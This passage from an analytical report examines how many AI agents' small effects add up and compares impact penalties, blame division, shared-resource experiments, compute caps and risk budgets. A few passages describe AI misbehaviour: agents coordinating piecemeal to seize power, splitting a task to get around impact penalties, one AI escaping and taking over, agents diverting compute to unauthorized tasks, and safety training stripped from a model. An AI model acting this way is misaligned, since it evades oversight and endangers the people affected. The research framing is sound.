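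Agreement among agents isn't always harmful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to the stock's true value as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent the same commentary, which falsely claimed that the estimate of the stock's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. This time, the average pricing error rose with the share of AI agents, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they made up the whole market. An impact penalty could limit how much each agent trades, but wouldn't stop them all from believing the same false claim.

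A penalty can itself create a correlation in agents' behavior. If it leaves out groundwater, for example, every agent that has the penalty can use groundwater without being penalized, and thousands of them may switch to it at once.

Developers could shrink each agent's allowance as the number of agents grows. To keep the total within 10 even if every push goes the same way, the allowance has to be 10/*n*, which is 0.001 for 10,000 agents and 0.00001 for a million. But this is a cap on the total with equal shares, and it requires somebody to count the agents and revise the allowance for all of them, including those of competing companies.

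### When no agent makes a difference

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly raises the electric current running through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

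Some philosophers reply that steps with no effect on pain can't add up to agony, so at least some of the torturers must do a little harm. That is a good reply to Parfit's example, but it doesn't cover overdetermined harm, where more people or agents contribute than are needed to cause the harm. One agent can then make no difference to the outcome.

AI companies' web crawlers show how this could happen with AI. These programs download pages as training data, and Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that the crawlers overloaded some small code-hosting sites and took them offline. Suppose such a site fails when 100 crawlers visit at once, and 150 arrive. If any one of them had not visited, the site would still have failed because of the other 149.

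An inaction baseline removes only the agent's own actions and assumes that everyone else carries on. None of the 150 crawlers could restore the site by leaving, so by that standard none of them affects whether the site stays up, and none gets a penalty for the outage.

Uncertainty can partly fix the penalty. Suppose a crawler doesn't know how many others are coming and considers every number from 0 to 199 equally likely. The chance that exactly 99 others arrive and its visit brings the site down is then 1 in 200, so a penalty based on probabilities would be 0.5 percent of the penalty for an outage. If 200 crawlers each received that penalty, the total would equal the penalty for one outage, which is about right. But copies of the same model can often predict one another. If a crawler infers from its own decision to visit that its 149 copies will visit too, its penalty is zero again.

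One remedy is to compare the world with one in which none of the crawlers had acted. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula could do this if a single start signal controlled a company's whole fleet. The world in which the signal fails would then contain none of the company's agents, so the formula would count their combined impact. It would still leave out the agents of other companies. The comparison could also make an agent too cautious, because a crawler might stay away from a site that other crawlers had already brought down, even though staying away would achieve nothing.

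### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a hypothetical case in which designers deliberately combine low-impact AIs to get a large effect. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could deflect it. Saving the planet would have an enormous impact, so a single low-impact AI would not aim the laser. The designers therefore have one AI, Alice, supply the *x*-coordinate and another, Bob, supply the *y*-coordinate.

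Alice's objective counts only the possible worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no correct *y*-coordinate and will miss, so giving the right *x*-coordinate changes very little. Alice therefore gives it, even if she is almost certain that Bob is on. Bob gives the *y*-coordinate for the same reason, and the laser hits the asteroid. The designers still have some protection against other large effects. If Alice escaped and took over the world, for instance, the impact would be large whether or not Bob was on.

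The method works only if the AIs can't observe each other. If Alice and Bob were robots in the same room, each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behavior to become undefined in that case.

The same paper warns at the end that a series of AIs, each low-impact, could have a large impact together. It suggests making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but describes this as a patch for one problem rather than a guarantee.

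The patch would discourage deliberate teamwork between AIs. Without the patch, an AI could take one harmless-looking step toward seizing power and rely on other AIs to take the rest. An indifferent AI has nothing to gain from a plan that depends on what the others do. But most ways that small effects accumulate involve no plan, and in those cases the patch can fail or make things worse.

The table shows why, using a case in which harm occurs once a certain number of agents act. The full harm counts as 1, and each column gives the penalty for one agent under a different comparison.

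| Agents needed for harm | Agents that act | Others carry on as they are | Others treated as switched off | Compared with nobody acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Indifference helps when either of two agents could have caused the harm alone. It doesn't help with the 150 crawlers, because one crawler on an otherwise empty site is harmless. It also removes a protection that would otherwise exist when just enough agents act to cause the harm. In that case, an ordinary penalty would give each agent a reason to stop, because any one of them could prevent the harm by stopping.

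The laser belongs with this last case, because aiming it takes two AIs and exactly two are on. An ordinary penalty would have stopped Alice and Bob from firing, and Armstrong and Levinstein use indifference to get around that. Indifference can't also protect people from the combined effects of many AIs, because someone who wanted to aim the laser at a city could split the job in the same way.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves more generally that the safety of individual agents cannot guarantee the safety of the system they form.

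### Dividing the blame

If the harm depends on what the agents do together, someone can measure it for the whole group and then tell each agent its share. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) does this for teams of robots with a method called RECON. RECON addresses cases such as warehouse robots that are harmless one at a time but block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it together.

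The robots first plan how to do their own tasks. A central monitor then calculates a joint penalty, *R*, for the side effects of all the plans together. It divides this penalty among the robots, and they plan again. Robot *i*'s share of the blame is

Bᵢ = R × bᵢ / Σ bⱼ, with bᵢ = ½ (R_max + R − Rᵢ).

*R_max* is the largest joint penalty possible. *Rᵢ* is the smallest joint penalty that robot *i* could have achieved by changing only its own part, such as the size of its load, while the others did the same as before. (The full formula also includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

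Suppose that two robots with large shelves block a corridor, and that the joint penalty is 10, the maximum. Either could have cleared the way by carrying a small shelf, so *Rᵢ* is 0 for both. Each then has *bᵢ* = ½ (10 + 10 − 0) = 10 and gets half the blame, 5. If the second robot had no smaller shelf to carry, its *Rᵢ* would be 10 and its *bᵢ* only 5. The first robot would then get 6.7 and the second 3.3. The method assigns more blame to a robot that could have done more to prevent the harm.

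RECON also handles overdetermined harm. If three robots are in the corridor and two are enough to block it, no robot could have cleared it alone. If blame depended only on the difference each robot made by itself, none of them would get any. In RECON's formula, the *R_max* term leaves every robot with bᵢ = 5, so each gets a third of the blame.

Because of the same term, bystanders also receive blame. Suppose two robots block the corridor while 98 others work elsewhere. If bᵢ is 10 for each blocker and 5 for each bystander, the bystanders together receive 96 percent of the blame and each blocker only 2 percent. The blockers still rank highest, which may be why RECON worked well in larger teams. In the main comparison, the researchers selected only the half of the robots with the most blame to change their plans.

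Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated warehouse robots, underwater robots that carried chemical samples past coral, and kitchen robots that had to keep food away from garbage bins. The RECON method reduced side effects more than the alternatives in all three settings. The calculation for 100 robots took between four minutes and almost five hours, depending on the setting and the version of the method.

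In another test, two real robots made deliveries on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. Without any correction, the robots were in harmful situations in 40.33 percent of their states. The best version of RECON reduced this to 10.33 percent. A method that assigned each robot blame only for the difference it made reduced it only to 38.86 percent.

These are good results for a team with one owner, but the monitor must know in advance how much harm every combination of actions would do, or learn it from people's feedback. An engineer can specify this for a blocked corridor, but nobody can do so for AI's combined effect on trust or employment. The simulations also used a penalty that levels off as more robots join in, so an eleventh robot in a corridor adds little to it. If the harm has a threshold, the eleventh contribution may be the one that crosses it and causes the damage.

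RECON also ranks completing the task above avoiding harm. The robots look for plans that complete their tasks as well as possible, and reduce side effects only as far as those plans allow. If the best route runs past the coral, they take it. A cap reverses this order: people must first respect the limit, and do as much useful work as they can within it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) acknowledges that an earlier method with the same ranking as RECON is unsuitable for safety-critical harm. A developer could keep RECON's division of blame and put avoiding harm first, but some deliveries would then go unfinished.

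### Language models that share a lake

Agents that belong to different companies have no common monitor, so it matters whether they hold back on their own. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tested this with a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

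The five agents can catch a total of 50 tons of fish a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. A small excess depletes the lake quickly. If each agent takes 12 tons, 40 of the initial 100 tons remain after the first month and double to 80. After the second month, 20 tons remain and double to 40, which is less than the 60 tons the agents would take in the third.

The researchers tested 15 models in this game and in two equivalent ones, about a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in only 53.3 percent of runs. Most of the smaller models used it up in the first month. When the researchers removed the discussions, the more successful models overused the resource 22 percent more.

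Groups also lasted four months longer on average when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Philosophers use the term universalization for asking what would happen if everybody did the same. This reasoning leads an agent to consider the combined effect of all the catches instead of the difference its own catch makes, which is roughly what a group baseline would do in a formula.

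GovSim's agents had no impact penalty, but the same fishing example shows when one would help. If five agents take 12 tons each, the lake holds 80 tons the next month. If one of them had not fished, the lake would have held the full 100. A penalty on that 20-ton difference could easily change an agent's behavior. If 500 agents share the lake and take 0.12 tons each, the total catch and the damage are the same, but one agent's absence would leave only 0.24 tons more. A penalty strong enough to restrain agents in a small group can therefore become negligible in a large one.

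Large groups also weaken the ordinary reasons to cooperate. Willis and colleagues had three language models write strategies for simple games, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever strategies earned the most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and most of the potential benefit was lost. In one of the games, each unit a player contributes is doubled and split equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64.

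The models in the original GovSim tests are now old. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated some of the tests and confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the reminder, while small ones needed it. In mixed groups, stronger models could get weaker ones to fish less. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) found that groups of four equal agents running GPT-5, and several other models, preserved a shared pool of money in every run.

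Borah's game made restraint fairly easy, though. An agent that took $3 gained one point but lost 0.75 points, because every agent received a share of what was left. Capability alone doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximize the group's revenue in a game where agents lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent.

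Staying within a shared limit is harder when the resource is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity running. Together, the copies needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. When the reserve could replace that much, they preserved it almost perfectly. When it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, their early requests averaged 21 percent above that maximum, and the reserve soon fell below the level at which it refilled fastest.

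The researchers calculated that the agents could have sustained the reserve, for example by switching off some of their flexible demand. Even a selfish user who cared enough about later rounds would have used less electricity. But the agents protected their supply in the current round and had less electricity later. They knew that heavy use could shrink the reserve, but they had no instruction to preserve it and couldn't talk to one another. The experiment is therefore a fair test of agents that each serve one customer, but not of agents that can negotiate.

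In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write their own laws in a version of GovSim. The agents could write short computer programs that set catch limits, imposed penalties or removed a member, and these took effect if a majority agreed. When there were enough fish for everyone, the share of communities that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 percent, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

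When the lake could not feed all five agents, the laws made almost no difference, and only 2.5 percent of communities survived intact. The agents often proposed removing a member but usually voted against it. One such law passed 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the member who would have to leave at once, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would come later. A starting reserve of 100 units raised survival to 27.5 percent.

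Agents that respect a shared resource also soon lose out to others that don't, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). If only one company gave its agents a strict impact penalty, competitors' agents could use up whatever its own agents left. The paper notes that people have sustained shared resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with each offense. These measures apply to everyone who uses the resource.

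### Great harm within a cap

A cap on the total has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't limit any one agent's share. If harm starts at 10 and a regulator holds the total at 9, that total could come from 9,000 agents with an effect of 0.001 each or from one agent with an effect of 9. The two cases can affect people very differently. A loss of $10,000 may ruin one person, but ten thousand people will hardly notice losing a dollar each.

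One agent can also undo the restraint of the rest. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer instructed to act purely selfishly to groups of GPT-4o agents that had been fishing sustainably, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In another version of Borah's game, three agents chose first and a "king" could then take as much of the remaining money as it liked. GPT-5 had preserved the pool in every run among equals, but with a king it lost the pool in every run, after an average of 3.8 rounds out of 12. GPT-4o still preserved it every time.

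The group could sustainably take $60 from a full pool, so a firm cap on the total at that level would have kept the pool full despite the king. But the cap alone would also have let the king take $51 and leave $3 for each of the others. Preventing that would require adding a sharing rule.

A sharing rule still covers only the quantity that the cap measures. An agent that sabotages a power grid may use less electricity than one that writes advertisements all day, so a cap on AI's electricity use would not stop it. Impact regularization is meant for this kind of agent. A limit on each agent and a limit on the total cover different dangers. If each agent could shift a variable by at most 0.001, and all of them together by at most 9, neither one reckless agent nor many careful ones could push it from 0 to 10.

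## Caps on computing power and budgets for risk

Nobody can yet measure AI's effect on trust, employment or human control well enough to cap it, and the Silicon Boundaries still have no numerical limits. Regulators could instead limit something that comes before the harm, such as the computing power developers use or the probability of disaster they accept.

### Limits on a single training run

Developers count computing power, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Compute suits regulators because leading AI models need enormous amounts of it and the specialized chips that supply it are expensive and hard to make. In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium. He argues that AI chips are easier to control than uranium because manufacturers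 can build security mechanisms into them.

Aguirre would forbid any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP and stop any AI system from running faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* explain how to count the compute. A model's total includes the compute used to prepare its data and to create any other AI model whose output it learned from. Without this rule, a company could train a huge model, use it to teach a small one and declare only the small one. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. The United States would act first, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that can make advanced chips.

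Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace a developer would have reached Aguirre's limit about five months after that release.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set their limit a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would also require official approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost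 about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues set a low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The CO2 boundary is cautious for the same reason, but the history of the ice sheets gave scientists evidence of where the danger zone lies. The FLOP limit would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025 that used about four and five times that much computation. People could keep using existing models.

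Other proposals fall in between. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one that would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory. Another would define the limit by risk instead of compute. The thresholds of the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000, which suggests that no one knows much about the point at which training becomes dangerous.

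### What these limits leave uncapped

All these numbers apply to one training run or one AI system, so they don't limit how many there are. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and in practice might manage 40 percent of that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s at the start of 2026. In a year of 31.5 million seconds, they could perform

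15 million × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

That is enough for 190 training runs a year at Aguirre's limit, or 190,000 at the draft treaty's limit. The same chips could run 60 systems at once at Aguirre's top speed.

The total is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, it doubles about every nine months.

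A cap on the world's total compute would stop this growth, but the number of AI agents could still change. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on models that need less compute. If many weak agents push a market or an online debate in the same direction, switching to these less demanding models could increase the agents' combined effect without using more compute.

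O'Neill and colleagues suggest "compute budgets", which come closest to a limit on the total, but they do not give a number or say who would hold a budget.

A world cap would also need a rule for dividing the total among countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If governments froze the total at 15 million H100-equivalents and divided it in proportion to past use, the United States would keep 10.8 million and China 1.5 million. Equal shares per person would give the United States about 600,000 and China about 2.5 million. The American share is about 18 times as large under the first rule as under the second, while China's is larger under the second, so the two countries whose agreement matters most would prefer opposite rules.

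### How a fixed cap erodes

Better algorithms and data let developers get the same result with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to Aguirre's limit.

| Years from now | What a run of 10²⁷ FLOP achieves, in today's FLOP | Limit needed to keep capability where it is |
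|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |

After five years, the unchanged limit would allow models that today would take 243 times as much compute. To prevent this, the regulator would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, which would bring it down to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years. Aguirre's plan lets an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. But companies that had built data centers for the old limit would resist each cut, as farmers would if the nitrogen boundary fell by two-thirds a year.

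Drafts of these treaties show the same erosion. *Taking control* (2023) recommended an initial limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues chose the same figure two years later. If efficiency triples each year, the later limit permits about nine times as much effective computation.

Erosion also affects unmonitored chips. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years of progress at the same rate, they could train an equally capable model in about seven months. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those.

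Their solution is to restrict research into better AI algorithms as well. They admit that this is normally a bad idea, but they see no way around it, partly because progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. They expect enforcement to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Still, a government would find restrictions on research much harder to justify and to check than the limits on chips that the proposal began with.

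A cap on the world's total compute would also weaken over time. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If governments froze raw compute and this trend continued, agents could do three times as much work after two years and 17 times as much after five. The increase would be smaller if companies could not replace old chips with better designs.

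A limit on training also doesn't cover abilities a model gains afterwards. Osogami argues that the scale of computation is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are when their abilities come mainly from computing while they work. Aguirre's speed limit partly addresses this, but an agent could stay within the limit and still work on a problem for longer.

### How a developer spends a risk budget

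A risk budget is a total probability of harm that people tolerate and then divide among activities or developers. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain how one AI company could use it. The company first sets its tolerance, preferably as the probability of a certain amount of damage in a year. In their fictional example, the company tolerates a 1 percent chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage.

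The company then divides this budget among different capabilities. A company that wants to build a strong coding model might assign 0.7 percentage points to the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, leaving 0.3 for everything else. Experts then turn each share into a test score and a matching safeguard. In the example, a model that solves 60 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, needs a specified level of protection against theft. If the company can't provide that protection, it has to stop development until it can.

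Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the budget among the parts of a single AI system. They define risk as expected harm, which is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. The total budget is

B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(model).

Suppose the three budgets are 3, 3 and 4, and the estimated risks are 5, 1 and 3. The total risk of 9 is within the total budget of 10, but the risk from the training data is 5, which exceeds its budget of 3. CENTRY is a design for software that would estimate these risks continuously from what the system does, then restrict the part most likely to be responsible. It can't observe the risks directly, and people still have to decide how bad each type of harm is. Banerjee and Raju mention that the sum could include an extra term for interactions among several AI systems, but their design covers only one system.

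### Why separate tolerances do not bound the total

Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, yet they describe how a single developer may use it up. If *n* developers each spend a tolerance of *p* and their disasters are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For ten developers at 1 percent each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent.

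| Developers | Tolerance of each, per year | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | Above 99.9% |

To keep the total risk near 1 percent, each of the ten companies would have to accept only about 0.1 percent, and these shares would have to shrink whenever another company entered. That requires a cap on the total and a rule for dividing it. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerated level of risk, and point to American aviation rules that allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. But that rule limits the rate of failures, so the expected number of accidents still doubles if flight hours double.

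AI disasters may not be independent, because developers use similar methods. If one shared flaw would cause all ten disasters, the chance of any disaster in a given year is still 1 percent, but all ten would happen at once. Expected harm is easier to add up because it doesn't depend on whether the failures coincide. Ten developers who each accept a 1 percent annual chance of $500 million in damage together accept $50 million a year in expected damage.

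Experts' estimates suggest that AI already exceeds a risk tolerance of 1 percent a year. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* about the chance of a catastrophe, such as one causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause one within five years at 21.5 percent, or about 4.7 percent a year. For 18 of the 24 risks in the survey, the average estimate was above 10 percent over five years, or 2.1 percent a year. Saeri and colleagues emphasize that these are opinions rather than measured frequencies. Several of the risks also overlap.

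Nobody could easily prove that a company had exceeded its risk budget. A developer with a true risk of 1 percent a year has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and one with a risk of 5 percent has about a 60 percent chance. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that a developer had stayed within its budget. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking and that companies may underestimate risk, on purpose or not, to stay below a threshold. A cap on computing power would be easier to check because inspectors could count chips.

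A fixed risk ceiling can also conflict with a deadline for finishing a powerful AI system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge in units that each divide the danger by about 2.7. In its example, the finished system's danger without protection is 57 times the ceiling, so developers need at least ln 57, or about four, units before the deadline. If safety research might be too slow to produce them in time, no rule can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline, and a government committed to the ceiling would have to let the deadline slip.

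### From a boundary to a tolerated probability

Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh connected planetary boundaries with research on global catastrophes in *Integrating the Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk Paradigms* (2014). In their view, boundary researchers had said little about how crossing a boundary would affect people, and catastrophe researchers lacked a precise definition of a catastrophe. Their combined framework, Boundary Risk for Humanity and Nature, applies thresholds to human civilization as well as the environment, and treats the danger as a probability. They applied it to the phosphorus cycle as an example.

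To set a planetary boundary, researchers estimate where a threshold might lie, and people choose how large a chance of crossing it they will accept. The boundary is the level of pressure that gives that chance. If the threshold for losing the ice sheets were equally likely to lie anywhere from 350 to 550 ppm of CO2, a 5 percent tolerance would put the boundary at 360 ppm and a 50 percent tolerance would put it at 450 ppm. The actual boundary is 350 ppm, which under this assumption means accepting no chance of crossing the threshold.

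In a hypothetical case for AI, the threshold at which one training run would produce a system that people can't control lies somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹ FLOP, and each factor of ten is equally likely to contain it. Accepting a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold then gives a limit of 10²⁵·², or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This limit depends almost entirely on the assumed range. Starting the range at 10²⁷ and keeping the same top would make the limit more than 60 times higher.

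Experience could narrow the range. If developers trained models with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and nothing terrible happened, part of the range would look safe. But that inference works only if any harm would appear quickly and the algorithms stay the same. With better algorithms, a later run of the same size may produce a much more capable model.

This tolerance also differs from a developer's yearly one. A risk of 1 percent a year accumulates to about 63 percent over a century, but the chance that a given level of pressure lies beyond a fixed threshold doesn't grow just because the pressure lasts another year. Anyone who converts a boundary into a risk budget therefore has to specify which kind of risk the budget limits.

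### A ceiling on each system

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Operating Point, a ceiling that would limit the capability of each AI system separately. Toh and Jain argue that nobody should build or deploy a system above the ceiling, whoever its users are. The ceiling also takes account of behavior, society, governance and ethics. Systems below it would be sorted into three tiers, from simple models that anyone may download to powerful ones that only vetted organizations may use. Toh and Jain treat training compute as a rough first indicator, because its relationship to capability changes over time, and give more weight to tests of dangerous abilities.

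This avoids much of the erosion that affects a compute cap, because tests should reveal a dangerous small model however little computing power it took to train. But the ceiling permits any number of systems just below it. It also depends on testing the system people use, and anyone can modify a model once its developer has published it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of compute. Millions of models are already available for download, so even a perfect ceiling would not limit their combined effect.

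### Fixing the quantity or the price

Governments could tax compute instead of capping it. O'Neill and colleagues mention a tax that would make users pay for the damage they cause, so that they run a demanding AI application only if it is worth the cost.

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the standard test for choosing between the two in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator has to decide before knowing exactly how much companies value an extra unit of use. A cap fixes the amount they use but may turn out to be very costly for them. A charge limits their costs, but they will use more than the regulator expected if the activity proves more valuable. In the simplest case, the average advantage of a charge over a cap is

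σ² × (c − b) / (2c²).

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating the value of an extra unit, *c* is how fast that value falls as use grows, and *b* is how fast the harm from an extra unit rises. With σ² = 100 and *c* = 1, a charge is better by 40 if harm rises slowly (*b* = 0.2), and a cap is better by 200 if it rises steeply (*b* = 5).

A known threshold close to current use favors a cap, because going slightly past it would do enormous damage. The case is less clear for AI. If the threshold could lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, the expected harm rises gradually as compute increases, which weakens the case for a strict cap. The argument for a cap then depends on how bad and how permanent the disaster would be, and on whether companies would respond to a charge on compute at all.

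AI companies might hardly respond to a charge on compute. According to Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its spending kept growing at that rate, a charge that made compute 20 percent more expensive would delay the company by only seven weeks in reaching any given amount of compute.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives an economic reason for limiting total AI capacity. In its model, AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to unauthorized tasks, and the combined diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits every company. Each company ignores its own small contribution to that risk, so in an economy with one industry, and under certain conditions, a small coordinated cut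 in AI capacity leaves people better off.

With two industries, the result can reverse, so that more AI reduces total diversion. In Pinter's numerical example, one industry makes software and the other makes devices. More AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and expensive, which encourages the software industry's agents to do more useful work. A small charge on capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other, so a uniform charge or cap could restrict AI where doing so lowers welfare. Pinter constructed this example and did not base it on data. For the economy with one industry, he asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central guesses imply fairly little diversion for now.

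### Whether a cap could hold

A compute cap is easier to verify than most limits on AI because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues proposed that governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check whether each large group of chips was being used to train a new model or run an existing one.

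Inspectors would need continuous physical access at first. Scher and colleagues consider remote checks too immature, and note that an owner could decline to install the necessary software update. They also reject a voluntary register, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Scientists could detect cheating on the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air. The nearest equivalent for AI is a data center's electricity use, but it doesn't reveal what the chips are computing.

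Countries outside the agreement could undermine it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years. If the United States and China hold 82 percent of a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, other countries hold 2.7 million. Combined, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 11 days, although their many owners would have to link them first. Nearly every country with large data centers would therefore have to join the cap. Companies can also move, as developers did when Singapore paused new data centers.

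Smugglers already get around export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s. Gathered in one place, they could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and one of 10²⁷ in ten months. A low limit is therefore much easier to break in secret than a high one. The draft treaty tries to compensate by tracking every chip, and it would let members move from sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project if necessary.

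Companies could in theory agree on a limit among themselves, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety.

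Public statements in favor of caution are weak evidence of a secret deal, but the suit will make companies more careful about discussing a joint cap. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal cap set by a government largely avoids the problem, because companies obey a rule instead of making a deal.

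### The case against any cap

The main objection is that a cap would deprive people of the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines and cheaper energy. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo some benefits, but reply that existing models would remain available and that developers could still build specialized systems, such as self-driving cars. That would reduce the loss, but much of it would remain if the most valuable uses need more capable general models.

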